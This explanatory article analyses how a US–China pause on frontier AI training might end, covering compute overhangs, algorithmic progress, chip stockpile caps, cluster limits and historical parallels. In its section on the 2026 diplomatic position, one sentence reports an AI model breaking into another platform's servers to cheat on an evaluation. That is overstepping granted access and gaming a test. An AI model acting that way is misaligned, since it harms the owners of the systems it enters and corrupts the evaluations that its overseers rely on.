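# Restarting AI Training After a US–China Pause: Compute Ramps, Chip Caps, Cluster Limits and Shared Safety Research

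## Why the end of a pause could start a race

A pause in frontier AI training is an agreement to stop training AI models above a set limit, either for a stated time or until a stated condition is met. It binds the countries that sign it. Frontier models are the most capable ones at a given moment, and American and Chinese companies train most of them, so proposals for a pause centre on the US and Chinese governments. No such agreement exists, so any account of how one might end relies on proposals, mathematical models, figures for chips and data centres, and the history of arms control.

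The end of a pause could start a race because a halt on training stops only training. Each country can keep buying chips, building data centres and improving its techniques. When the limits lapse, it can use all of this at once, knowing that its rival can do the same. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has warned about this. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a mathematical paper on pacing AI development, the group thinks that compute left unused under an international agreement could lead to a very fast burst of progress once the agreement ends.

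### What builds up while training stops

A model's training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication, used to train it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It estimates that xAI's Grok 3, from February 2025, took about 3.5 × 10²⁶, nearly 17 times as much.

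Installed compute is the combined speed of all the working AI chips a country or company has. It determines how quickly a developer can reach a given amount of training compute, which is the total number of operations used to train a model. If each chip sustains 400 trillion operations per second, a thousand chips need 29 days to perform 10²⁴ operations (FLOP), while a hundred thousand need seven hours.

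Chips are the most obvious thing to accumulate during a pause, and a company can have ordinary business reasons for buying them. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of a US–China pause, divides a lab's compute among three uses: serving customers, research that makes models stronger, and research that makes them safer. The same chips can do all three, so a company that buys chips to serve its customers during a pause can use them for training afterwards. Companies are already spending heavily without a pause. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank, expected America's biggest technology companies to spend some $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, about 2 percent of US GDP.

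Stockpiled chips can't train a model until they have power, cooling and fast connections to one another. A group of chips linked closely enough to train one model together is called a training cluster. Building the data centers and securing their electricity is slow, and Carnegie lists grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition as tightening constraints on American construction. A party that finishes this work during the pause can start large training runs as soon as the limits lapse.

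An inspector can count chips and measure a building's power supply, but cannot count the unpublished methods a laboratory has developed. Researchers can keep improving algorithms and training data in secret, through experiments small enough to stay under the limit. Epoch's data show how much such work can matter. GPT-4 scores about 126 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. A small model that OpenAI released in August 2025, gpt-oss-120b, scores about 140, with less than a quarter of GPT-4's training compute.

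The overhang is the gap between what a developer is allowed to train and what its chips and methods would let it train. Gains in chips and methods multiply each other. If a developer has four times as many chips as before, and its methods need half the compute for the same result, it can do eight times as much.

### Sprint and breakout

There are two ways to use an overhang, and they call for different treaty terms. A sprint is a lawful surge in training after a pause ends. A breakout is a forbidden advance, usually secret, while the limits are still in force.

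A company could finish a data centre in the last month of a pause, fill it with chips it has declared, and start a giant training run the morning after the pause expires, all without breaking a rule. Better inspection would not prevent this, even if inspectors watched every rack go in. Only a term that limits what the company may build before the pause ends, or one that remains in force afterwards, would slow it down.

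The other problem is that a government might break an existing rule, for example by training a model on hidden chips in the third year of a five-year pause. Its rival then needs a way to find out and enough time to respond before losing its position.

Still, the risk of a sprint after the pause is connected to the risk of cheating during it. In Gan's model, installed compute keeps growing even when both sides honour the pause, so a cheat could reach the frozen frontier faster in the second year than in the first. A government that expects to lose the sprint also has a reason to break out before the pause ends.

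A fast restart is not necessarily dangerous in itself. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* separates the danger of keeping a model of a given capability in use, which adds up month by month, from the danger of each step to a stronger model. A lab that pauses early restarts with more compute and spends fewer months at each later capability level. In the paper's worked example, this reduces risk by more than the months of waiting add if the pause begins before month 12.8 of development. A later pause raises the total risk. But this result assumes that the danger of a step rises only in proportion to speed. If it rises more steeply, catching up fast can add risk. This seems more likely when two rivals restart together, since each has a reason to cut its safety checks short.

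### The balance between the two countries

Both governments would judge a pause by how it changed the balance between them in models and installed compute. The United States leads in both, by very different margins.

Epoch finds that every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The data run to December 2025. Of the models released that month, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152 on Epoch's index and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 scored just under 145.

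More recent but less direct evidence suggests a smaller gap. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. This only roughly approximates the national gap, because some open-weight models are American and some Chinese models are closed. In July the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which ranked third on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind one model each from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to scaling01's 2026 blog post *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* gives a more cautious estimate of "several months or more". Four to seven months is a fair estimate for 2026.

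The United States has several times as much AI compute as China. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) puts US capacity at roughly ten times China's. Carnegie reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, a background note to the group's earlier scenario *AI 2027*, uses a US advantage of five times. These figures are all either well over a year old or taken from a scenario, and they don't measure quite the same thing.

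The AI Futures Project argues that a large lead in chips produces only a short lead in models because both countries spread their chips over many companies and uses. The lead in models depends on how much compute goes into a single project. The AI Futures Project estimates that Google, probably the most compute-rich American company, has about 15 percent of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI has 5 to 10 percent, and DeepSeek has barely 1 percent. Copying also helps the follower. In Gan's model, ideas that spread from the leader account for 81 percent of the follower's progress at the outset, although that number follows from the model's assumptions and nobody has measured it. Scattered chips matter for a pause because a government could use the time to gather them into one national project, and so gain strength without buying more.

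An example with invented numbers shows how a pause can preserve the gap between two countries' models while their computing capacity changes. Country A begins a two-year pause with 10 units of installed compute and a model seven months ahead of Country B's. Country B begins with 2 units. The next big model needs 1,000 unit-days of training, which means one unit would take 1,000 days and ten units would take 100 days.

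| | Start of pause | End, if B builds faster | End, if A builds faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of A's best model | 7 months | 7 months | 7 months |
| A's installed compute | 10 | 20 | 80 |
| B's installed compute | 2 | 16 | 4 |
| Days A needs for the next model | 100 | 50 | 12.5 |
| Days B needs for the next model | 500 | 62.5 | 250 |

The top row stays the same for two years because neither country trains a new model, so watching only the models would miss the change in compute. If B builds faster, its wait for the next model shrinks from well over a year to about two months, and A's compute advantage almost disappears. If A builds faster, its advantage grows from 5:1 to 20:1, leaving B in a far weaker position at the restart than at the start of the pause. The example overstates what both countries could do, because it assumes that each puts every chip into one training run, which no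 country does today. Even so, it shows why a promise to stop training would not be enough on its own to satisfy either side.

### The diplomatic position in December 2026

Calls for restraint grew through 2026, first inside the AI companies. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI firms signed a petition urging the US government to help "pace" the industry. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down will China follow suit* (2026) linked the petition to an incident a week earlier, in which an OpenAI model broke into the servers of another AI platform, Hugging Face, to cheat on an evaluation.

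On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that leading labs "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Elon Musk of xAI replied within hours that "Dario is right", and Sam Altman said OpenAI would take similar steps. An article in China's state-run Global Times, *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), quotes all three and attributes their appeal to a wish to protect market dominance.

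In Washington's first response, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would make the United States lose its competitive edge over China, according to a Reuters story cited in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026). Just before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month, Campbell (2026) thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but saw an opening for narrower cooperation on the worst risks (*The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal*).

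The cooperation that followed was narrow. On September 25 the White House announced that the two countries would set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. Beijing did not immediately comment, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). The two governments also created a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026) gave November as the deadline for their next high-level exchange on the risks and benefits of advanced AI. In late November, in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that humans must stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how that would work.

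None of this limits training, because an incident channel lets one government tell another that something has gone wrong, and the Shenzhen statement concerns the use of weapons. In early December Amodei said that the United States should pause only if China does too. He called the chances "very low" but added that "we should try", according to International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026). Most advocates of a pause attach the same condition. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* reports that even Pause AI, which it considers the most extreme such organisation, mainly asks for an international pause under a treaty that China would also sign.

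### Two proposals and four terms

The most detailed treaty text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligence built with present methods as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth of GPT-4's training compute, and monitor those above 10²². Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. The halt would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which could take decades.

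The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) is a year-by-year scenario that includes a restart. In Gan's summary, the US and China reach agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when models match top human experts, and resume in 2040. Semafor's report on the launch, however, described a pause of only "a couple of years". Before the pause, both countries train in data centres open to each other's auditors and raise a shared ceiling on capabilities at the same rate and time, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the plan.

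Four terms could shape what happens when such a pause ends. A stockpile cap limits the AI chips a party may hold, whether installed or in storage. A limit on training clusters restricts how much linked capacity a party may have ready before the restart. Shared safety research would let both countries learn from the pause, so that neither has to choose between safety and keeping up. A ramp raises the permitted amount of training compute in steps instead of lifting every limit at once. None of these terms directly covers unpublished methods, and the ramp can allow for them only by starting lower than it would if chips were the only consideration.

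## Estimating how large the jump could be

Anyone drafting terms to prevent a sprint needs to know roughly how large it could be. A limit that could prevent a fivefold jump in training compute might do little to prevent a hundredfold one. The size depends on how much capacity builds up during the pause and how much of it developers can use once the limits lapse.

### Two models of a restart

*Cruxes for overhang*, by Zach Stein-Perlman (AI Impacts, 2023), describes two simple models of a restart. In the catch-up model, developers return to the curve they would have followed without a pause. In the old-pace model, they resume where they stopped, at their earlier speed, so a two-year pause leaves them two years behind.

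The models give very different estimates. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Suppose a two-year pause begins when the largest model has been trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about as much as xAI's Grok 4. Under the catch-up model, a developer could start a run of 1.25 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 25 times as large, as soon as the pause ended. Under the old-pace model, the developer would need two more years to reach that size.

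Stein-Perlman thought the truth lay somewhere in between but did not know where. Developers learn from each large run how to do the next one, so a run of 10²⁸ FLOP would go better for a team that had finished one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. Better models also bring in revenue, investment, staff and data, and they help researchers build the next model. A pause would interrupt all of this, which makes a full return to the curve less likely.

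Some of these feedback loops would survive a training-only halt, because companies could keep selling and using their existing models. That matters more now than it did in 2023. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue reached an annual rate of $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. In October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents, AI systems that write and run software, had recently been doubling roughly every month. Developers would still lose practice with very large runs, so they probably wouldn't be back on the curve on the first day. But a drafter has good reason to plan for something closer to the catch-up model than to the old pace.

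Even the catch-up model produces a jump only if the limit disappears suddenly. This could happen if, for example, an agreement expires on a fixed date or a government withdraws after a shock like the launch of Sputnik. AI Impacts' essay therefore advises policymakers to decide in advance what will follow a ceiling on training compute, and suggests a ceiling that rises gradually.

### The jump formula

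A drafter can make a first estimate with three numbers:

jump = (yearly growth of installed compute × yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency)^(years of pause)

The gain in algorithmic efficiency is the factor by which better methods reduce the compute needed for the same result. If a developer needs a third as much compute each year for the same result, the gain is a factor of 3 per year.

With illustrative growth of 2.5 for installed compute and 3 for efficiency, a two-year pause gives:

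- from hardware, 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25 times;
- from algorithms, 3 × 3 = 9 times;
- together, 6.25 × 9 = about 56 times.

The result is a jump in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. After the pause, the developer could train a model that would have taken 56 times as much compute with its earlier methods. Capability rises much more slowly than compute, so the model would not be 56 times as capable.

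If training compute normally grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. A 56-fold jump then equals about a year and a half of ordinary progress, all available at once. After a two-year pause, a developer making that jump would be only about six months behind where it would have been without the pause.

The six months are missing because developers' largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of chips, partly because the leading companies have been taking a larger share of that supply. The formula assumes that a developer's share is the same after the pause as before. If a government quadrupled that share by gathering scattered chips into one project, the jump would be 225-fold and the project would be fully back on the curve.

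The length of the pause has the greatest effect because it is the exponent. At the same growth rates, the jump is 7.5-fold after one year, about 420-fold after three and nearly 24,000-fold after five. The five-year figure illustrates the limits of the formula as well as the risk of a long pause, since it assumes that growth doesn't slow for five years. A drafter would also need to calculate the jump separately for each country, since one may build faster than the other.

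### Current figures for the inputs

For hardware, the illustrative figure of 2.5 is close to the current one. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that compute capacity had grown by a factor of 2.6 in a year, a little slower than in 2025, when it roughly tripled. The formula uses this growth in total capacity. It is easy to confuse with another Epoch AI figure, of exactly 2.5, for the yearly growth in capacity added each quarter, which Epoch AI says has fallen from roughly 6 in 2023.

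The figure for algorithms is much less certain. Epoch AI's older paper, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, found that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, which is a factor of 2.8 a year, with a range from 1.8 to 5.3. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimated a factor of about 3 a year, based on the falling price of running open models after removing the part due to cheaper hardware. But this measures how efficiently models run, and training efficiency may change at a different rate.

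Anson Ho's best guess is far higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), he estimated the gain at about 10 times a year once all stages of training are included, with an 80 percent chance that it lies between 2 and 50 times. He added that his answer might change from one day to the next. If hardware grows 2.6 times a year, his range implies a two-year jump of between 27-fold and nearly 17,000-fold.

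The estimates vary partly because researchers are measuring different things. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach found a gain of only about 1.6 times a year when data and model size stay fixed. At the other extreme, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests that the compute needed to match a known capability might fall by a factor of 60 a year. That figure suits a follower reproducing a leader's results, but would be a poor guide to how fast the leader can advance.

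A pause would probably change the rate as well. Some methods help more as training runs get larger. Ho describes an experiment comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If much of the measured progress comes from running a few such methods at ever larger scale, limiting scale would slow that progress. Ho thinks better training data also accounts for much of the progress, and a company could keep improving its data throughout a pause.

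A further problem for a drafter is that researchers confined to small runs could not fully test methods that work best at large scale, so nobody would know how much efficiency would be gained at the restart. For a pause that limits the size of training runs, 3 is a reasonable planning figure and 10 a sensible stress test.

### Would the growth continue during a pause?

The formula assumes that growth from a period when companies were free to train larger models would continue when they were not. In 2023, Jeffrey Heninger, also of AI Impacts, looked for evidence on this in several hundred graphs of other technologies, drawn from a database with 135 entries and a set of 21 case studies. He looked for cases where an outside cause halted steady progress and the technology then rapidly returned to its old trend.

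The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 as industry turned to the war, while engineers went on developing jet engines for aircraft. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time, and speeds rose very quickly for two years. They never quite reached the old trend, and then progress stopped again. Optical cables showed a clearer return to trend, but the delay was technical, because the next generation needed three design changes to work together. That makes it weak evidence about a pause that governments impose.

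Heninger concluded that catch-up growth is uncommon, and that AI would more likely resume at a similar or slower pace after a ban. He gave three reasons. Governments often extend temporary bans or replace them with permanent rules, as happened after scientists halted some genetic experiments in 1974. Investors and skilled workers leave a field that looks closed. And an important input improves more slowly if its main customer disappears, which could happen to AI chips if large training runs became illegal.

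Heninger's survey is a good reason not to treat a jump as certain, but weaker evidence that one would not happen, because few of the technologies had gone through the right kind of pause. Readers suggested the naval treaties between the world wars as a counterexample, but he found the available warship tonnage figures too unreliable to show whether the treaties were one. A US–China pause with a fixed end date would also differ from an open-ended ban, because companies and governments would know when their new chips would become useful for training again.

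The main reply to Heninger is that AI depends on compute to an unusual degree, and that compute keeps getting cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49 percent more performance each year since 2023. The market for these chips also extends well beyond frontier training. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced frontier developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, even counting the chips that serve their customers. The rest goes to smaller developers, recommendation systems and other uses that a ban on large training runs would still allow.

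Demand could still fall, since many investors are paying for models that do not exist yet. In a middle case, spending on chips stays level. If a country starts the pause with 100 units of installed compute, and its stock grew 2.6-fold in the previous year, about 62 of those units are new. With level spending and 49 percent more performance per dollar each year, it adds about 92 units in the first year of the pause and 137 in the second, ending with about 328 units, or 3.3 times its original stock. If it halved its spending, it would still end with more than twice its original stock.

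This calculation ignores chips that wear out and assumes that chipmakers would keep improving their products for a market that had stopped growing. Still, it shows that hardware could build up substantially during a pause without an investment boom. The table combines three assumptions about chips with three about algorithms for a two-year pause.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | No new chips | Level spending on chips | Installed compute grows 2.6 times a year |
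|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 2.6-fold jump | 8-fold | 17-fold |
| 3 times | 9-fold | 30-fold | 61-fold |
| 10 times | 100-fold | 330-fold | 680-fold |

With an efficiency gain of 3, the plausible range for the jump is about 30-fold to 60-fold. The column for no new chips shows that even a complete freeze on chips would leave a ninefold jump at that rate, which matters to anyone choosing whether to cap hardware or software. Uncertainty about algorithms also affects the estimate more than uncertainty about chips does. Going from level spending to continued rapid growth only doubles the jump, while raising the efficiency gain from 3 to 10 makes it 11 times as large.

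### If AI systems do the research

The formula measures how much larger the first training runs after a pause could be. It leaves out how quickly developers would move from one model to the next, which could change greatly if AI systems were doing most of the research. Some researchers expect this to cause an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors, which then make further improvements even faster.

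Tom Davidson's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (Forethought, July 2026) estimates how much a build-up of chips would accelerate such an explosion. It examines *Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation, not a forecast. As Davidson describes it, the plan pauses software progress from about 2030 but lets the world's stock of compute keep growing. The "dry tinder" is the capacity this leaves unused.

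In the scenario, compute grows about fivefold (0.7 orders of magnitude) a year, so it is roughly 100 times larger after three years. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. A hundredfold increase is two tenfold increases, so he estimated that the explosion would be 5 × 5 = 25 times as fast if the deal collapsed in 2033, taking about two weeks instead of a year. By 2040 compute would have grown another hundredfold, and the explosion would be about 600 times as fast.

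The growth rate in the first step comes from a scenario in which both governments allow an enormous build-up. At the current rate of 2.6 times a year, three years would bring about 18 times as much compute. The same rule would then make an explosion about seven times as fast, so one that would have taken a year would take seven weeks instead of two. This is still a serious problem for a government trying to detect and respond to a broken agreement.

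The fivefold speed-up in the second step is a judgement, since nobody has observed an intelligence explosion. It may be too high because having more researchers work at once does not always speed up research. Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report, listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, that the difficulty of dividing up work and recombining the results could hold back even millions of automated researchers. If each tenfold increase in compute only doubled the speed, Davidson's hundredfold build-up would make the explosion 4 times as fast, rather than 25 times.

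In another respect, his estimate is too low because it counts only chips. Under the plan, companies publish their new algorithms and an international body decides which are too dangerous to use. A country that broke the deal could adopt all the banned algorithms almost immediately. More companies and countries would also have enough compute to start an explosion, so each government would have more rivals to worry about.

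How much this matters depends on what would have happened without the plan. Davidson points out that if uncontrolled AI development were already 99 percent likely to end in human extinction, a faster explosion could hardly make things worse. But if the risk were 10 percent, and a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented an explosion, the build-up could create a new danger. He remains sympathetic to the plan but leans towards holding hardware back at first.

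These estimates rest on inputs of very different quality. Growth in installed compute is estimated from sales data and is fairly well established for the recent past. The gain in algorithmic efficiency is a statistical estimate that could be wrong by a large factor. The estimates also depend on judgements about whether either trend would continue during a pause and how compute affects the speed of an intelligence explosion.

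### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61

Unlike Heninger's technologies, nuclear testing had rival governments waiting for a ban to end, and it is the closest historical example of a sprint. The most detailed American history is *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Ogle, 1985), published by the US Department of Energy. William Ogle was a scientist who had helped run the American tests.

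In August 1958 President Eisenhower announced that the United States would suspend nuclear testing for a year from October 31 while it negotiated a test ban with the Soviet Union. It might then extend the suspension year by year. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to begin negotiations on October 31 but not to a moratorium. But both countries had stopped testing by early November, and neither tested again for almost three years.

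Khrushchev ended the moratorium on August 31, 1961, and Soviet testing began the next day, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive. The Soviet Union then carried out 45 tests in 65 days, or about five a week. Fourteen of them exceeded a megaton, the explosive force of a million tons of TNT. Ogle's account gives the largest as 63 megatons, but *A Review of Nuclear Testing by the Soviet Union at Novaya Zemlya* (Khalturin, Rautian and colleagues, 2005), which draws on later Russian publications, puts it at 58. It remains the most powerful bomb any country has exploded. Because no treaty bound either side, this was a sprint rather than a breakout, although the United States had almost no warning.

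John S. Foster Jr.'s foreword to Ogle's account describes the Soviet programme as carefully and deliberately prepared. Foster wanted the United States to stay ready for further tests, so he had a reason to stress Soviet planning. But the pace of the tests supports him, since a country could hardly improvise 45 nuclear explosions in nine weeks. The Soviet Union also had a suitable site, the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya, which it had chosen for its largest atmospheric tests in 1957, before the moratorium began.

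Soviet workers started digging tunnels for underground tests there in 1960, during the moratorium, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit. This shows that Moscow was preparing to test again at some point. But work on the tunnels stopped for a time when atmospheric testing resumed, and the first underground test at the site was in 1964, so the tunnels do not explain the speed of the 1961 series.

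The United States, by contrast, had dismantled most of its testing infrastructure in Nevada and the Pacific after the 1958 suspension. It resumed underground testing in Nevada on September 15, 1961, two weeks after the Soviet tests began, but did not start its main atmospheric series in the Pacific until April 1962. Foster calls the return to testing technically agonising and very costly.

When the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests everywhere except underground, the United States tried to avoid a repeat by adopting Safeguard C, a commitment to stay ready to resume testing in the prohibited environments. Officials responsible for this work commissioned Ogle's history as a guide for anyone who might have to restart testing quickly. Readiness was still hard to maintain. Foster warned in his foreword that by 1985 underground testing was preserving only a small fraction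 of the capability that atmospheric tests would need.

The formula would not have predicted what happened in 1961, because it assumes that each side's capacity grows at a known rate. The Soviet advantage came from one country preparing while the other let its test sites run down. AI developers would be less likely to lose their readiness, since they could keep their data centres and engineers busy serving customers. This makes a one-sided sprint less likely than in 1961, and a sprint by both countries more likely. The skill most at risk would be managing very large training runs, which nobody could lawfully practise during the pause.

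## Capping the chips each side may hold

A stockpile cap would limit how many AI chips each side may hold, much as the 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran's store of enriched uranium. It would reduce only part of the jump at the end of a pause, because developers could keep improving their methods. No countries have agreed to cap AI chips, so the evidence on how a cap might work comes from a draft treaty, a scenario, estimates of how many chips exist, and the naval arms control of the 1920s.

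### What counts, and in what unit

The common unit is the H100-equivalent, the speed of one Nvidia H100 chip. Scher and colleagues put this at 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Their draft treaty also multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles, which gives the H100 a score of 989 × 16 = 15,824. A manufacturer could not hide capacity by building a chip that is fast only on shorter numbers, because an 8-bit chip with twice the H100's 16-bit speed would get the same score.

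A cap on the number of chips would be easier, but it would loosen with every new chip generation. Suppose a country holds 80 units of compute and replaces every chip with one that does 2.5 times the work. It now holds 200 units with the same number of chips. Under a cap measured in H100-equivalents, it would have to retire five old chips for every two new ones.

Large models need memory as well as speed, so Scher and colleagues' draft covers any group of chips that exceeds either the speed or the memory of 16 H100s. Most AI chips rely on high-bandwidth memory, separate components placed next to the processor, and analysts often track those. But *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* points out that a chip from the company Groq has none, so a cap that counted only high-bandwidth memory would record the chip's memory as zero. The chip keeps its memory on the processor itself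 and moves data about 15 times as fast as Nvidia's B200.

Scher and colleagues found no sharp line between AI chips and other advanced chips, so they include hardware built for other purposes if its owner could use it for AI. Phones and laptops can stay outside the cap for now, because no government could secretly link enough of them to train a frontier model. The AI Futures Project estimates that training one would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* would tax or redesign consumer chips only if their production were on course to roughly double, which would happen in the mid-2030s on current trends.

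A cap should count stored chips as well as working ones. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running, assuming a three-month delay between sale and use. A cap on working chips alone would have missed about a fifth of the total, and a party could increase that share by leaving its chips in crates until the pause ended. Scher and colleagues would also count broken and surplus chips as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction, so that a country couldn't declare chips broken and repair them later.

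Chips abroad are harder to assign. Scher and colleagues make each government responsible for the chips within its jurisdiction, which suits inspectors, who need to know where the chips are. But under *Plan A* the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and a purely territorial count would credit them to Mongolia. The alternative is to count by owner, as Epoch AI does in its data, crediting rented chips to the cloud company and not to the lab using them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates on this basis that five American companies own over 70 percent of the world's AI compute.

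Ownership is the better basis for a cap, because an owner can cut off a renter. But a Chinese lab could still rent American-owned chips in a third country and start a giant run after the pause without owning any itself, so a treaty would need a separate rule on renting.

### The baseline date and the quantity to limit

If a cap freezes each party's chips at what it held on a certain date, the choice of date greatly affects how much compute each may keep. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) warns that states expecting a ban on advanced AI might stockpile chips beforehand. Announcing a future date would reward them for doing so. Even without stockpiling, ordinary growth would change the balance. If the United States held 80 units and China 8, and the American stock doubled each year while the Chinese stock quadrupled, a six-month delay would raise the baselines to 113 and 16. The American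 advantage would fall from 10:1 to about 7:1.

A date in the past gives no such reward but depends on good records. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes its title question as unanswered. Epoch AI estimated that its public data on computing clusters covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's total in early 2025, and about 2 percent of the chips Nvidia designed for sale in China. Negotiators would need the confidential sales records of chipmakers and server companies.

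Those records would miss smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million). If China held 8 percent of the 20 million sold worldwide, or 1.6 million, smuggled chips would make up about two-fifths of its stock. Leaving them out of the baseline would give China a reason to hide them. Including them would reward the smuggling, but it would get the chips disclosed, which matters more to a rival worried about a secret project.

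Drafters must also decide whether to limit each side's total stock of chips, yearly additions to it, or factory output. A limit on the stock requires a full inventory of both countries. A limit on additions requires only a record of new chips, which Barnett considers much easier to track than chips already sold because few factories make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces around 90 percent of the most advanced processors in AI chips. A limit on factory output would be the simplest to check, but it would not determine who gets the chips, and it would leave spare factory capacity for a rapid buildup as soon as the limit lapsed.

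Scher and colleagues' draft allows a limit on yearly chip production, set high enough to replace ageing chips and permit modest expansion. An executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, would have to impose the limit by consensus, so either government could block it. The draft relies much more on monitoring chip use than on limiting the number of chips.

### Four rules compared

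The table covers a two-year pause. The United States starts with 80 units of compute and China with 8. Without a cap, the American stock doubles each year and the Chinese stock quadruples. These growth rates are invented to show how the rules differ. The last two columns multiply each country's growth in chips by nine, because methods that improve threefold a year improve ninefold over two years.

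| Rule | US stock after two years | Chinese stock after two years | US advantage | US jump in effective compute | Chinese jump in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 320 | 128 | 2.5:1 | 36-fold | 144-fold |
| Proportional freeze | 80 | 8 | 10:1 | 9-fold | 9-fold |
| Equal ceiling of 80 | 80 | 80 | 1:1 | 9-fold | 90-fold |
| Equal additions of 20 | 100 | 28 | 3.6:1 | 11-fold | 32-fold |

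Having no cap favours the country whose chip stock grows faster in percentage terms, which in this example is China. Its stock rises from a tenth of America's to two-fifths. But the American lead also grows, from 72 units to 192, so each government could tell its public that it had gained.

A proportional freeze favours whichever country would otherwise have lost ground. That is the United States if China would have been catching up. But if the American stock grew 2.6-fold a year and the Chinese stock only 1.5-fold, the United States would have about 541 units to China's 18 without caps, a ratio of 30:1. China would then do better with its stock frozen at a tenth of the American one. Each government's view of a freeze would depend on how well it expected China's chip factories to do and how much it expected export controls to hold them back.

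An equal ceiling of 80 units stops American growth at once and lets China's stock grow tenfold. At the growth rate in the example, China would reach the ceiling in about 20 months. If its stock grew only 2.6 times a year, it would have 54 units after two years. The ceiling therefore allows China to catch up, but China would still have to obtain the chips.

Equal additions of 20 units, or ten a year, keep the American lead at 72 units while reducing the ratio to 3.6:1. In the table, replacements for worn-out chips don't count toward the limit. If a fifth of each country's chips wore out every year and the limit of ten covered all new chips, after two years the United States would have shrunk to 69 units and China would have grown to 23. Both would settle at 50 if the rule stayed in force indefinitely, so counting replacements could turn a modest concession to China into eventual equality.

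The type of cap also affects how a country could gain by lying. Under a proportional freeze, a country that declares more chips gets a larger allowance, so inspectors would have to look for inflated figures and worthless chips. A country already at the limit under an equal ceiling would gain by declaring fewer chips than it has.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

Governments have capped weapons by ratio before. The Washington Naval Treaty of February 6, 1922, limited the total tonnage of battleships and battlecruisers that each of five powers could keep. The eventual limits were 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy, a ratio of about 5:5:3:1.67:1.67.

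Several of the treaty's terms resemble ones a chip cap would need. Scher and colleagues note that the parties supplied inventories of their capital ships, agreed to notify one another of replacements, and had to scrap dozens of ships that the treaty lists by name. Negotiators measured fleets by weight rather than number of ships. They also limited each new battleship to 35,000 tons and its guns to a calibre of 16 inches, so that better designs would not make the ratio meaningless.

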